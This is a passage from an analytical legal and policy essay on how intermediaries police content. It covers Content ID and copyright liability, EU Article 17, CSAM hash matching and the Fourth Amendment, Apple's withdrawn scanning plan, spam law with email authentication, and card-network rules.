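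Google said in its 2018 report *How Google Fights Piracy* that it had spent more than $100 million on Content ID. Smaller sites can buy fingerprinting from specialist companies such as Audible Magic, whose customers have included Facebook, SoundCloud and Vimeo. AI music services have since adopted fingerprinting.

### Why YouTube built more than the law required

Dates in the court file complicate Sag's suggestion that the Viacom lawsuit spurred the development of Content ID. YouTube said it investigated Audible Magic's technology in spring 2006, at the suggestion of record companies, and licensed it that October. It said it began background work on its own video fingerprinting that fall and active development in January 2007, two months before Viacom sued. As the defendant, YouTube had an interest in looking cooperative, but an independent document supports the general sequence. In September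 2006, Warner Music Group (2006) announced that it would license its music to YouTube, using a "content identification and royalty reporting system" that YouTube planned to release by the end of the year.

The lawsuit therefore can't have started the work, though the threat of one might have. The lawsuit itself may have accelerated the work or made the system more useful to television companies. According to Viacom, an employee working on a tool to alert copyright owners wrote that "we're just trying to cover our asses so we don't get sued". Filings in *Viacom International, Inc. v. Youtube, Inc* (2010) record that in May 2006, before Google bought YouTube, a Google vice president reported that a media executive had called the site a "Video Grokster". Karim gave another reason in a memorandum to YouTube's board that March. He noted that the company had no legal duty to monitor, but thought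 it would benefit from removing "blatantly illegal" material likely to attract criticism.

Licensing explains the form of the system better than liability does. A company that only feared being sued would need to block videos but not to calculate royalties, which was part of the plan from the beginning. YouTube and Warner Music Group agreed to share advertising revenue from users' videos containing Warner's music, and YouTube (2006) told users that they could share these videos without worrying about removal. Warner made a similar agreement with Dailymotion, a French video site that also used fingerprinting to calculate royalties and find material to remove. Dailymotion was not a defendant in the Viacom case, which suggests that record companies could obtain this design without that lawsuit.

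Viacom argued that YouTube had used Audible Magic's fingerprinting as leverage, offering it only to companies that licensed their content. YouTube denied this and produced a January 2007 letter in which an official of the Motion Picture Association of America, the film studios' trade group, wrote that YouTube was willing to block anything registered with Audible Magic. The courts never had to decide who was right, because the safe harbor allowed either policy.

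Advertising gave Google its own reason to identify videos. Justin Hughes, a law professor, suggested to Sag that Content ID might have had nothing to do with Viacom. A company that chooses advertisements based on what people watch cannot easily claim not to know what they are watching. After acquiring YouTube, Google ran advertisements only on videos covered by a partner agreement, which it said was to avoid profiting from unauthorized uploads. Under that policy, a popular home video with an unlicensed song earned nothing until the song's owner agreed to share the revenue, and Content ID made such agreements possible on a large scale.

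This commercial motive came partly from copyright law. A host that earns money directly from infringement it can control may lose the safe harbor, which makes it risky to sell advertisements on unlicensed videos. Warner could charge for a license only because it had a right to withhold its music. The most plausible account is that copyright liability led YouTube and the record companies to negotiate, and that the prospect of shared revenue led them to a system that did more than block videos.

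Later events fit that account. YouTube kept Content ID and continued to invest in it after winning in court in 2010 and again in 2013, although theory predicts that it would have dropped such an expensive safeguard. By then the system was a source of income and a term of YouTube's licenses.

Firms without YouTube's advertising business had less to gain from a filter, yet many adopted one. Sag names Dropbox, SoundCloud, Tumblr and Twitch, among others, and calls such arrangements "DMCA-plus" because they go beyond what the statute requires. One unnamed company told researchers that the law left "too much uncertainty" and that the risk was "potentially catastrophic". Veoh, a smaller video site, went bankrupt between defeating Universal Music in the trial court in 2009 and winning the appeal in 2011. A safe harbor that takes years of litigation to establish may offer little protection to a company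 that can't pay its lawyers.

Political pressure mattered too. In 2011 and 2012 Google helped defeat two bills in Congress that would have required internet companies to do more to fight piracy. It then adopted some similar measures voluntarily, such as lowering the search ranking of sites that attracted many removal notices. Sag thinks companies make such concessions partly to avoid a stricter law and partly because they prefer filters they designed themselves.

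Many copyright owners use software to find infringing copies and then send ordinary DMCA notices, so users keep their statutory right to reply. Under a private DMCA-plus system, the company and the copyright owner write the rules. Sag worries that copyright law will then matter only as much as they want it to.

### The European Union's Article 17

The European Union came closer to making filters compulsory. Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive applies to services that store large amounts of copyrighted material uploaded by users, give the public access to it, and organize and promote it for profit. The article treats these services as communicating the material to the public themselves, so they need the copyright owner's permission.

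A service without permission is liable unless it meets three conditions. It must have made its best efforts to get permission. It must have made its best efforts, by high professional standards, to keep out works for which the owners have supplied the necessary information. It must also remove infringing material when notified and try to prevent the same work from being uploaded again. The second condition closely resembles Content ID, in which an owner supplies a reference and the service checks uploads against it.

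By its terms, the directive creates no general duty to monitor, much like section 512. But when Poland challenged Article 17, the EU's Court of Justice acknowledged in 2022 that large services would in practice have to use automatic tools to check material before publication. It upheld the article because of its safeguards for users. Services must not block lawful uploads such as parodies and quotations, and a person must review users' complaints. The Court added that a filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material would be incompatible with freedom of expression.

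Germany's 2021 law turns this requirement into numbers. It presumes that certain short extracts are lawful, including up to 15 seconds of film or audio, if they make up less than half of the original work and the user combines them with other content. A service generally can't block such an extract automatically and has to wait for a complaint. Software can apply these limits almost directly, since it can measure the length of a match much more easily than it can recognize a parody.

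Article 17 probably changed YouTube less than its competitors, because YouTube already had most of the systems needed to comply. Article 17 also makes Content ID harder for YouTube to abandon, however US liability rules change. The directive has lighter rules for services less than three years old with annual turnover below €10 million, which delays the cost of compliance for new companies.

### What Cox changes

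In *Cox*, decided on March 25, 2026, the US Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability to inducing infringement and providing services tailored to it. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, and seven joined the opinion, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026).

The case followed a 2018 appeals court ruling, in a lawsuit by the music company BMG, that Cox did not qualify for the safe harbor because it had not reasonably carried out its policy on repeat infringers. Sony and other music companies argued that Cox kept infringing customers to preserve its subscription revenue while cutting off those who did not pay their bills (Harness IP, *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs*, 2026). In 2019 a jury found that Cox had willfully enabled the copying of more than 10,000 works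 and awarded almost $100,000 for each (Stohr, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*, 2026). An appeals court threw out the award and the finding of vicarious liability, leaving only contributory liability for the Supreme Court to decide.

Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, disputes how the head of the US Copyright Office reads the ruling and argues that the decision "did not tell ISPs to ignore infringement". That is true of the holding, but an internet provider that ignores infringement now faces much less risk. Justice Sotomayor's concern that the safe harbor has lost its purpose is therefore strongest for companies like Cox, because they charge a flat fee and so seldom profit directly from infringement, and because a court is unlikely to find that internet access is tailored to infringement.

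A video host, by contrast, stores the files, can remove them, and may sell advertising beside them, all of which can support a claim of vicarious liability. *Cox* did not change that doctrine. Viacom also accused YouTube of inducing infringement, using the founders' emails as evidence of intent, and a plaintiff could still make that argument. The safe harbor remains useful against both claims, so hosts still have a reason to act on notices and terminate repeat infringers' accounts.

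If the pressure does weaken, internet providers should be the first to change, because they earn no licensing income from warning or disconnecting customers and lose a subscription each time they disconnect one. Hosts that bought filters only because they feared lawsuits may drop them when their contracts come up for renewal. YouTube has the least reason to change, because removing Content ID would mean renegotiating its music licenses and finding another way to comply with Article 17.

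## Child abuse images and hash matching

YouTube kept Content ID after winning in court partly because the system earned money. Many online companies also match files against databases of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), although the matching brings in no revenue and US law does not require them to look for CSAM.

### A duty to report but not to search

Federal law makes it a crime to produce, distribute or knowingly possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code also requires online providers that know of apparent CSAM on their services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. But the section does not require providers to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for the material, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *United States v.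 Johnson* (2026).

The U.S. *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. It extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, but did not add a duty to search. It also required providers to preserve the contents of a report for a year instead of 90 days.

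Providers that don't search for child abuse images seldom have any to report, so economic theory predicts that some firms will avoid searching, much as YouTube stopped letting viewers flag copyrighted videos. In 2020, Google sent NCMEC 547,875 reports, while Apple sent 265. Yet most of the largest social networks and file hosts do search.

The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) attributes the companies' detection tools to the "legal and reputational risks" of unlawful activity on their platforms. The court said this as background and made no finding about motive, but the companies' incentives are consistent with it. A copy of a known abuse image is illegal whoever uploads it, so a host can delete it without legal analysis and without losing legitimate business. By contrast, a video that matches a film might be a lawful parody, and even an unlawful one may attract viewers.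 Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal charges, so a host that knowingly keeps such an image risks prosecution. Federal law also limits providers' liability for handling abuse images in order to report them, which removes one reason not to search for them.

### How the matching works

In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA, a program for recognizing copies of known abuse images. Microsoft let other companies and NCMEC use it for free. Unlike an ordinary hash, the perceptual hash that PhotoDNA computes stays similar when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. Roughly, the program converts the picture to a standard form, divides it into a grid and records how brightness varies in each part as a list of numbers.

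The software compares two pictures by measuring how far apart their lists of numbers are, and reports a match if the difference is below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but produces more false matches. A company that sets the threshold is therefore partly deciding how many innocent users' files it is willing to have its staff examine.

A trained reviewer at Google looks at a file and classifies it as CSAM, and the company stores the file's hash, but not the picture itself, in a database. Google then computes hashes for users' uploads and looks for matches. Its video tool, CSAI Match, can recognize part of a known video inside a longer one, according to the D.C. Circuit. When Google finds CSAM, it removes the file and reports it to NCMEC, sometimes automatically and sometimes after an employee has confirmed the match.

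NCMEC and similar organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, share lists of hashes with companies. Once somebody has identified an image, every participating service can detect copies of it without its own staff finding the image first. Sharing makes detection affordable for services that could not build a database alone, but it also spreads any mistake in the list.

Stephen Johnson's case shows how the system helps enforce the law against users. In October 2020 Google's software flagged videos in his online storage account and sent NCMEC 19 reports, covering about 220 files, without any employee having looked at them. NCMEC's computers forwarded the reports to a police task force. The investigation began with this evidence, which came from a product feature that no statute required, and led to a search of Johnson's home and a 90-month prison sentence.

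NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing more than 61.8 million images, videos and other files, according to its *The work never stops* (2026). These totals are a poor measure of how much abuse occurs. Reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, but Fight the New Drug, an advocacy group, relays NCMEC's warning that this did not mean less harm. The number fell partly because companies could now bundle reports about the same viral material. It can also fall when a company encrypts its users' messages, because the company can no longer see what they send.

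### Why US law leaves searching voluntary

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. A company that the government compels to search may count as a government agent. *Online service providers and child exploitation* says that the boundary is often unclear and that the consequences are severe, since a court could exclude whatever the company found and the prosecution might fail. A law forcing every provider to search could therefore make some offenders harder to convict.

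The boundary is unclear partly because the government can turn a company into its agent without giving an order. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to railroads that tested their workers for drugs under federal rules, even where the rules permitted the tests but did not require them. The government had removed legal obstacles to testing, made plain that it wanted the tests, and arranged to share the results. Defendants in CSAM cases have argued that the mandatory reporting system similarly makes providers agents of the government.

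In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or agent and had searched a user's email without a warrant. AOL's filter had matched one of four images attached to Walter Ackerman's email, and AOL stopped the email and closed his account. NCMEC then opened the message and its attachments. The opinion, by future Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch, treated that as the search, while AOL's own scanning remained a private search.

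Other courts have drawn the same distinction. Mondaq's *Second Circuit clarifies that independent actions taken by ECSPs* describes a case in which the Second Circuit agreed that NCMEC was governmental but treated scanning by Kik, a messaging service, as private. The Wisconsin Supreme Court also treated Google's scanning as private, in an opinion published by FindLaw. So far, neither the reporting duty nor a company's general wish to avoid trouble has been enough to make its scanning a government search.

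Courts disagree about what the police may do after a match. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that police needed a warrant to open attachments Google had flagged. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* traces a split among the appeals courts to this ruling. The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth in *United States v. Maher* (2024). A Google employee had once examined an identical file belonging to somebody else, but nobody at Google had looked at Maher's copy. The court thought the match might well justify a warrant, but not a search without one.

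The Fourth Circuit has since taken the same side, while the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits allow police to open an exact match without a warrant. In *Johnson*, the D.C. Circuit declined to choose between these positions. It noted that Google's video tool also matches altered copies, so a match does not prove that a reviewer has already seen that exact file. It assumed that the detective needed a warrant but still allowed the evidence, partly because he had relied in good faith on a magistrate judge's advice that he didn't need one.

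These constitutional rulings limit police conduct and do not forbid companies to scan, but they give companies a reason to have a person review files before reporting them. If an employee has already looked at a user's file, the police can usually look at the same file without a warrant, even in the stricter circuits. In Brillhart's case, Yahoo had a person check every file it reported, while Google relied on a hash match for one of the four files it reported.

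The courts in these cases did not decide whether Congress could order providers to search. A court might uphold such a law under an exception to the warrant requirement, and the good-faith rule might keep much of the evidence admissible in early cases. Still, Congress would risk disrupting a system that already produces millions of reports. US detection therefore depends on the law punishing possession and requiring reports, while neither requiring nor forbidding searches.

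Some proposals would put more pressure on companies without ordering them to search. *Internet.gov*, a note in the California Law Review, examined the EARN IT Act, a bill that would have removed providers' Section 230 protection and created a commission to recommend best practices. It argued that exposure to so many lawsuits would effectively force companies to follow the recommendations, which would bring their searches under the Fourth Amendment. Park (2025) raised a similar concern about the Cooper Davis Act, a bill on online drug sales that combined a reporting duty with a ban on deliberate blindness. Identifying a drug sale also depends heavily on context, so automated searches for sales would make more mistakes than searches for known images.

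The proposed STOP CSAM Act would let victims sue online services and app stores that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly host CSAM. Recklessness usually means disregarding a substantial risk, so a company could be liable without knowing about a specific file. Supporters expect lawsuits to change companies' practices, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, fears that companies will weaken end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message. A Senate amendment to the annual defense bill included the proposal, but the House version left it out, and Congress had not published a final text by December 5, 2026, according to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026).

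### Apple's withdrawn plan

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would look for known abuse images on users' iPhones. Other companies generally searched files on their own servers. Under Apple's plan, the phone would compute a perceptual hash of each photo just before uploading it to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, and compare the hash with a list of known images. It would then upload the photo with an encrypted record of the result. Apple could read the records for matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then check the pictures and, if they were CSAM, report the account to NCMEC.

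The 30-match threshold made a false accusation very unlikely. If the software wrongly matches one innocent photo in a million, a user who uploads 100,000 photos has just under a 10% chance of at least one false match. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in the same account is far below one in a trillion, the limit Apple had set itself. Real errors are not fully independent, because people take many similar pictures, so Apple also planned the human check. The drawback of the threshold was that someone with 20 known abuse images would go unreported.

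Supporters could argue that the plan protected both children and privacy. Apple would have learned nothing about photos in accounts below the threshold, while a company that scans on its servers needs access to everybody's pictures. The design could also have allowed Apple to encrypt stored photos so that it could not read them, and still search for known abuse images. People whose abuse has been recorded have a strong interest in that search, because each new copy exposes them again.

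The best argument against the plan was that a government could order Apple to search for other material, such as a banned political image. Only the hash list restricted the software to CSAM, and users could not inspect the list. A company that has built such a system can no longer truthfully say that it is unable to comply with such an order, so it has to refuse. Apple promised to refuse, and said it would use only hashes supplied by at least two child-safety organizations in different jurisdictions. The two-source requirement would have made secret additions harder, but it could not have stopped a country from passing a law that openly demanded them.

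Zittrain found that lawmakers tended to add duties where companies already monitored their users, which gives some support to the critics' prediction about future governments, although nobody can prove it. Lawfare's *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning* also concluded that scanning on users' devices had too many technical, legal and policy uncertainties to be adopted at the time.

Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 after protests from privacy advocates and abandoned it in December 2022. On the day it confirmed the withdrawal, it announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. It later adopted its critics' main argument, that searching for one kind of content could lead to wider surveillance. No US statute required the plan or prevented Apple from dropping it. Where companies search voluntarily, a strong public reaction can lead them to drop a safeguard as well as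 adopt one.

### Europe's temporary permission

In the European Union, companies need legal permission to search private messages, even when they do so voluntarily. The ePrivacy directive protects the confidentiality of communications, and in December 2020 its rules began to cover messaging apps and web-based email. In response, Facebook switched off some of its detection in Europe, while several other companies continued theirs. NCMEC said that reports relating to the EU fell by 58% over the following 18 weeks. Because the legal change applied to Europe, a fall in EU reports is better evidence that the change was the cause than a worldwide fall would be. The episode also suggests that even legal uncertainty can make a large company turn off a working system.

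The EU adopted a temporary exemption in 2021, extended it once and then let it lapse in April 2026. By June national governments were trying to revive it (Euronews, *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime*, 2026). On July 9 the Parliament voted for a more limited version (European Parliament, *Combating child sexual abuse*, 2026), and the Council, which represents the governments, approved the exemption later that month. It now expires on April 8, 2028, according to Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks*. The exemption allows companies to search but does not require them to.

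The permanent law is still under negotiation. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order a service to look for known images, new images and attempts to groom children. Critics objected that an order covering encrypted messages would force companies to scan on users' devices, as Apple had planned to do. In 2023 the Parliament proposed narrower orders that exempted end-to-end encrypted services, and in November 2025 the Council dropped compulsory detection from its position. Repeated short extensions make investment risky, since a company that builds a detection system for European messages can't be sure of being allowed to use it after April 2028.

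### Ofcom and intimate images

Britain has moved closer to requiring a particular technology. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, services must reduce the risk of illegal content, and the regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes on how to comply. Its first codes recommended hash matching for CSAM on certain services. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of May 18 extended the recommendation to intimate images shared without consent.

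In September Ofcom (2026) opened an enforcement program and said platforms should have hash matching in place by the end of the month. A platform without it would have to prove that its other systems were effective. The rule formally leaves the choice of design to the company, but installing the technology Ofcom has named is safer than trying to persuade Ofcom that something else works equally well. Section 2258A, by contrast, does not name a technology or require a US provider to justify not searching.

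Ofcom recommends using a database such as StopNCII, which a British charity launched in 2021. A person who fears that someone will share an intimate picture can create a hash of it on their own device and submit that instead of the picture. Participating services then check users' uploads for the same or similar images. For the victim, this is much better than complaining to each site separately after the picture has spread.

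Intimate images of adults are harder to judge than CSAM because the same file may be lawful when its subject posts it and illegal when a former partner does. A hash doesn't indicate whether the subject consented, so services have to rely on the person who submitted it. Someone could submit a hash of another adult's lawful picture, much as a careless Content ID partner can claim somebody else's song. Services therefore need a way to correct mistakes, particularly for adults who publish such images for a living.

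### New images

Hash matching can recognize only images that somebody has already identified. A new abuse image or sexual deepfake made with an AI model is not in any database, and running the same request again usually produces a different image. Once a reviewer or victim has added an image to a database, matching can stop copies from spreading, and Ofcom's recommendation covers deepfakes in that sense.

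The volume of AI-related material is hard to judge from NCMEC's figures. NCMEC counted 67,000 reports involving generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI services submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, none of which contained information that investigators could act on. NCMEC's *Generative AI* puts the 2025 total at more than 400,000, apparently excluding Amazon's reports. Only about 7,000 reports concerned users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM, while more than 12,000 concerned abuse images that companies had found in training data.

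To find new images, a company can use a classifier, a program trained to estimate whether a picture shows abuse. But abuse images are rare among ordinary uploads. Suppose a service receives 100 million pictures a day, of which 100 are new abuse images. A classifier that detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would find 90 abuse images and flag about 100,000 innocent pictures. Fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct, so the company would need many reviewers to examine its users' private photographs.

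Errors can be serious even when a person does check. In 2021 a San Francisco father photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor, and Google flagged the pictures. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. Matching against a database of known images would have been very unlikely to flag the pictures, because they were new.

The operator of a hosted AI model can refuse to generate an image or check it before the user receives it. A social network can check the image only if somebody uploads it, and a person who runs an open-weight model at home may never do so. The model's developer can therefore intervene against newly generated images in ways that hash matching doesn't allow, which helps explain why some newer offenses apply to the image generators themselves.

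## Spam law and email authentication

Mail providers also scan their users' messages without a legal duty to do so. Their motive is simpler because their customers are the people who receive spam, and a provider that lets too much through loses customers and pays to store the spam. By contrast, a person who wants a deepfake is the image generator's customer. Spam does not meet Kraakman's condition that private incentives to stop the misconduct be missing or weak, so it is a good test of whether a conduct law adds anything to product design.

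### What CAN-SPAM forbids

The U.S. Congress passed the *CAN-SPAM Act* in December 2003. Congress estimated that unsolicited commercial email made up more than half of all email at the time, up from 7% in 2001. The Act allows companies to email advertisements to strangers until they object, and some critics called it the "You-Can-Spam" Act, according to Cloudmark's *Ten Years of CAN-SPAM*. The Act also overrode most state laws on commercial email, including a California law that would have required consent.

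Senders must not falsify a message's routing information or use a misleading subject line. They must identify unsolicited advertisements as advertisements, give a postal address and provide a working way to opt out. They must stop within 10 business days of an opt-out request. Penalties can rise if a sender also harvests addresses from websites or sends the mail through other people's computers without permission.

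Mail providers have almost no duties under the Act, which exempts "routine conveyance" of other people's messages. A provider harmed by spam can sue the sender for up to $100 per message with false routing information, and up to $25 per message for other violations. The Act does not affect providers' policies on refusing mail, and Section 230 separately protects good-faith blocking, so a provider can generally refuse a message even if it complies with the Act.

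### Why the FTC rejected a registry

Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to plan a do-not-email registry like the national do-not-call list. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) advised against creating one, because spammers could use it to find working addresses. A marketer would submit its mailing list and get it back without the registered addresses. A spammer could do the same and compare the two lists to see which addresses worked. Storing the registry as hashes would not prevent this, because the spammer could hash its own list and see which hashes were removed.

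The FTC also doubted that it could enforce a registry. Telephone billing records show who placed a call, but spammers could easily disguise where an email came from. One large provider collected more than 45 million spam messages in 2003 and linked only about 2.6 million of them to a responsible person. It found enough evidence to sue or warn 91 parties, spending an average of 133 hours on each. Investigators often had to trace payments instead, and cutting off spammers' card payments later became a separate tactic against spam.

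The FTC therefore wanted a reliable way to authenticate senders first. AOL, Yahoo and Microsoft were already backing competing systems. The FTC said it would encourage these efforts and might consider a compulsory standard if the industry failed to agree on one. In November 2004, the FTC and the National Institute of Standards and Technology held a summit on email authentication. The government never imposed a general standard, although in 2017 it ordered federal civilian agencies to authenticate their own mail.

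### How a provider checks a message

Suppose a shoe shop emails an offer to a customer. The shop's mail server gives the customer's provider a return address, which the customer usually doesn't see. It then sends the message, including the "From" line that the customer does see. The basic email protocol verifies neither address, so a spammer can put the shop's name in both. Three newer systems let the provider check the message against records that the shop publishes in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of domain names.

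The first system is SPF (Sender Policy Framework), in which the shop publishes a list of servers that are allowed to send its mail. When a server connects, the customer's provider looks up the list for the domain in the return address and checks whether the server is on it.

DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to the message. The shop's server hashes the message, including the "From" line, and signs the hash with a private key. The provider fetches the matching public key from the shop's records and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.

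A spammer could pass both checks using their own domain and still show the shop's address in the "From" line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) prevents this by requiring the domain in the "From" line to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The shop also publishes a policy in which it asks providers to either take no special action on messages that fail, treat them as suspicious, or reject them.

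After the shop's message passes authentication, the provider still has to decide whether it belongs in the inbox or the spam folder, because spammers can authenticate their own domains as easily as the shop can. However, authentication lets the provider track complaints against each domain, and it stops spammers from exploiting the shop's good reputation.

Strict policies can also block legitimate mail. A message from the shop can fail SPF when it is automatically forwarded, because the forwarding server is not on the shop's SPF list. A mailing list that adds a footer can invalidate the DKIM signature. In April 2014 Yahoo began asking other providers to reject mail from Yahoo addresses that failed DMARC, which disrupted many mailing lists.

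### Whether senders obeyed the Act

Established companies mostly followed CAN-SPAM. In a test reported in *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), FTC staff signed up for email from 100 leading online merchants and then opted out. All the merchants offered a way to opt out, and 89% honored the request. In a sample of the merchants' messages, 94% included a postal address, though staff did not check whether the addresses were valid.

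Spammers mostly ignored the Act. MX Logic, a filtering company, examined 10,000 spam messages a week during 2004 and found that 97% broke the law, according to Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* (2005). Monthly compliance was as low as 0.54% in July and reached 7% in December. Because the sample contained only spam, these figures are weak evidence of how ordinary marketers behaved.

*An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2010) found that the Act had no observable effect on the volume of spam or on the number of spam emails sent from within the United States. Compliance with two of the three rules studied did not change, and compliance with the third fell. *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015) summarizes a later analysis of 5.5 million messages from a 15-year period, which found that detention deterred spammers but fines did not.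 The two results are compatible, since a law may have little effect when it passes and still deter people when courts imprison offenders. Neither study measured what senders did before the Act.

Filters and other measures that the Act did not require had a clearer effect. In the summer of 2005, FTC staff posted email addresses online to attract spam, and two free email services blocked 86% and 95% of what arrived. Another provider limited how much mail each customer could send and stopped customers' computers from bypassing its mail server. Spam sent from its network through hijacked computers fell almost to zero.

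The filters also caught mail that people had asked for. The FTC cited an estimate by Assurance Systems, an anti-spam company, that providers blocked or filtered 17% of such mail. Customers who miss a bank statement or an airline ticket may complain or switch providers, but people often don't know what a filter has removed, so Felix Wu's point about hosts applies here too.

### Canada's stricter law

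Canada's anti-spam law took effect in July 2014. It generally requires consent before a company sends a commercial message, although a recent purchase can count as implied consent. Businesses face penalties of up to C$10 million per violation.

Cloudmark, which sells email filters, compared mail volumes before and after the law. Spam originating in Canada fell by 37%, and the total volume of email in the country fell by 29%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Spam Plummets 37% in Canada*. But ITBusiness.ca reported that spam's share of the email Canadians received hardly changed, rising from 16.5% to 16.6%. Together, these figures imply that other mail fell about as much as spam. For every 1,000 emails before the law, there would have been 710 afterwards, with spam falling from 165 to about 118 and other mail from 835 to about 592.

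Cloudmark thought much of the missing mail came from marketers who lacked the consent that Canada required. The loss matters less if recipients did not want the mail. In *Report Demonstrates Initial Effectiveness of Canadian Spam Reduction Law*, CIPPIC welcomed a 24% fall in mail from "grey area" marketers, who used methods such as easily missed checkboxes. Geist (2017), a Canadian law professor who supports the law, cited a study in which Canadians opened more of their commercial email and complained less often over the following three years. That is consistent with marketers removing uninterested people from their lists.

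It is harder to tell whether the law stopped spammers or pushed them abroad. Information Age's *Canada’s anti-spam law* notes that spam from other places grew over the same period. The Canadian government's *Canada's anti-spam legislation* reports that Canada had seven of the world's top 100 spamming organizations in 2014 and none by 2019, but an organization that moved abroad would also disappear from the Canadian count. The law had limited power over foreign senders, and 53% of the spam Canadians received came from the United States.

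### The bulk-sender rules

In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced stricter rules for bulk email senders, and began enforcing them in February 2024. Google applies its rules to those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, while Yahoo did not set a numerical threshold. Some of the requirements resemble CAN-SPAM's but are stricter and easier for software to check.

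| | CAN-SPAM | Google and Yahoo |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's identity | No false or misleading routing information | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Unsubscribing | A working reply address or online method | One click, for marketing mail |
| Time to stop sending | 10 business days | Two days |
| Complaints | No limit | Below 0.3% |
| Postal address | Required | Not part of the bulk-sender rules |

For one-click unsubscribe, the sender puts an unsubscribe link in the message's header. The mail app can then show its own unsubscribe button, so the user does not have to find a link in small print or log in to a website.

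CAN-SPAM has no equivalent to the complaint ceiling, so a company can obey the Act and still have trouble reaching its customers. A company that sends 5,000 messages reaches the 0.3% ceiling when 15 recipients mark them as spam. Google advises senders to stay below 0.1%, which for this company means fewer than five complaints.

Microsoft followed in May 2025 with rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail. It required SPF, DKIM and DMARC and recommended a visible unsubscribe link, but did not publish a numerical limit on spam complaints.

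Google presented its rules mainly as a security measure, because attackers could hide among bulk senders that had not secured their systems. It later said Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a reduction of 65%. This drop shows that senders responded, although authenticated messages can still be spam.

### Whether the providers needed a law

The order of events suggests that providers would have built most of this without CAN-SPAM. The FTC found in 2004 that providers' standard policies prohibited unsolicited bulk email, which the Act allows. Many providers also kept lists of approved marketers and removed those who attracted too many complaints, an early form of today's limit on complaints. The technical standard for unsubscribe links in message headers dates from 1998, five years before the Act.

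Providers also wanted to reduce the cost of handling spam, which made up about 80% of AOL's incoming mail in 2003. Fraudsters posing as banks and payment companies gave them another reason to authenticate senders. By 2008, both Yahoo and Google had agreed to block unauthenticated mail that appeared to come from PayPal, years before DMARC existed.

The other view is that the law supplied the definition of lawful mail that the filters enforce. The similarities in the table give this some support, especially on unsubscribing. However, the FTC said the Act's opt-out rules codified existing best practices, so both the Act and the providers' rules may come from what responsible marketers already did.

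Filters also depart from the legal definition. The Act covers only commercial mail, but the FTC reported in 2004 that providers' filters could not distinguish commercial mail from other mail. Gmail also filters political email, which the Act does not cover. The Republican National Committee sued Google over this in 2022, and a federal judge dismissed the case the next year, partly because of Section 230. Google applies the same bulk-sender rules to recipients in Canada and the United States, although only Canada generally requires consent. If the legal definition determined Google's rules, they should differ between the two countries.

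The Act probably made a smaller contribution by making opt-out links nearly universal among established companies. Providers can treat a missing link as a warning sign, and an unsubscribe button is more useful when most marketers have a system for handling opt-out requests. Pressure from the FTC may also have sped up authentication. In October 2005, a year after the summit, the Direct Marketing Association told its members to authenticate their email or face discipline. But the largest providers did not require bulk senders to use all three systems until almost 20 years later, so any effect on the timetable was modest.

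## Payment network rules

Spam filters hide advertisements for counterfeit pills, but sellers still need a way to collect money from the people who see the ads. Most Western customers pay online by card. Visa and Mastercard run the largest card networks, and their rules can lead to changes in a website even without a court order.

### How a card payment works

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains that when someone buys pills from a website by card, the sale involves the customer, the merchant, the card network and two banks. The issuing bank supplied the customer's card, and the acquiring bank collects payments for the merchant. The website sends the card details to the acquiring bank, which asks the issuing bank for approval through the network. The request includes the amount, the acquiring bank's identity and country, and a merchant category code, a four-digit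 number for the seller's line of business (5912 means a pharmacy). If the issuing bank approves, it sets the money aside and usually transfers it about a day later.

A rule can stop a payment in several places. The acquiring bank can refuse to open an account for the merchant, or close one. The issuing bank can decline every payment that carries a particular code. The network seldom deals with the merchant directly, but it can fine the acquiring bank or bar it from signing up merchants.

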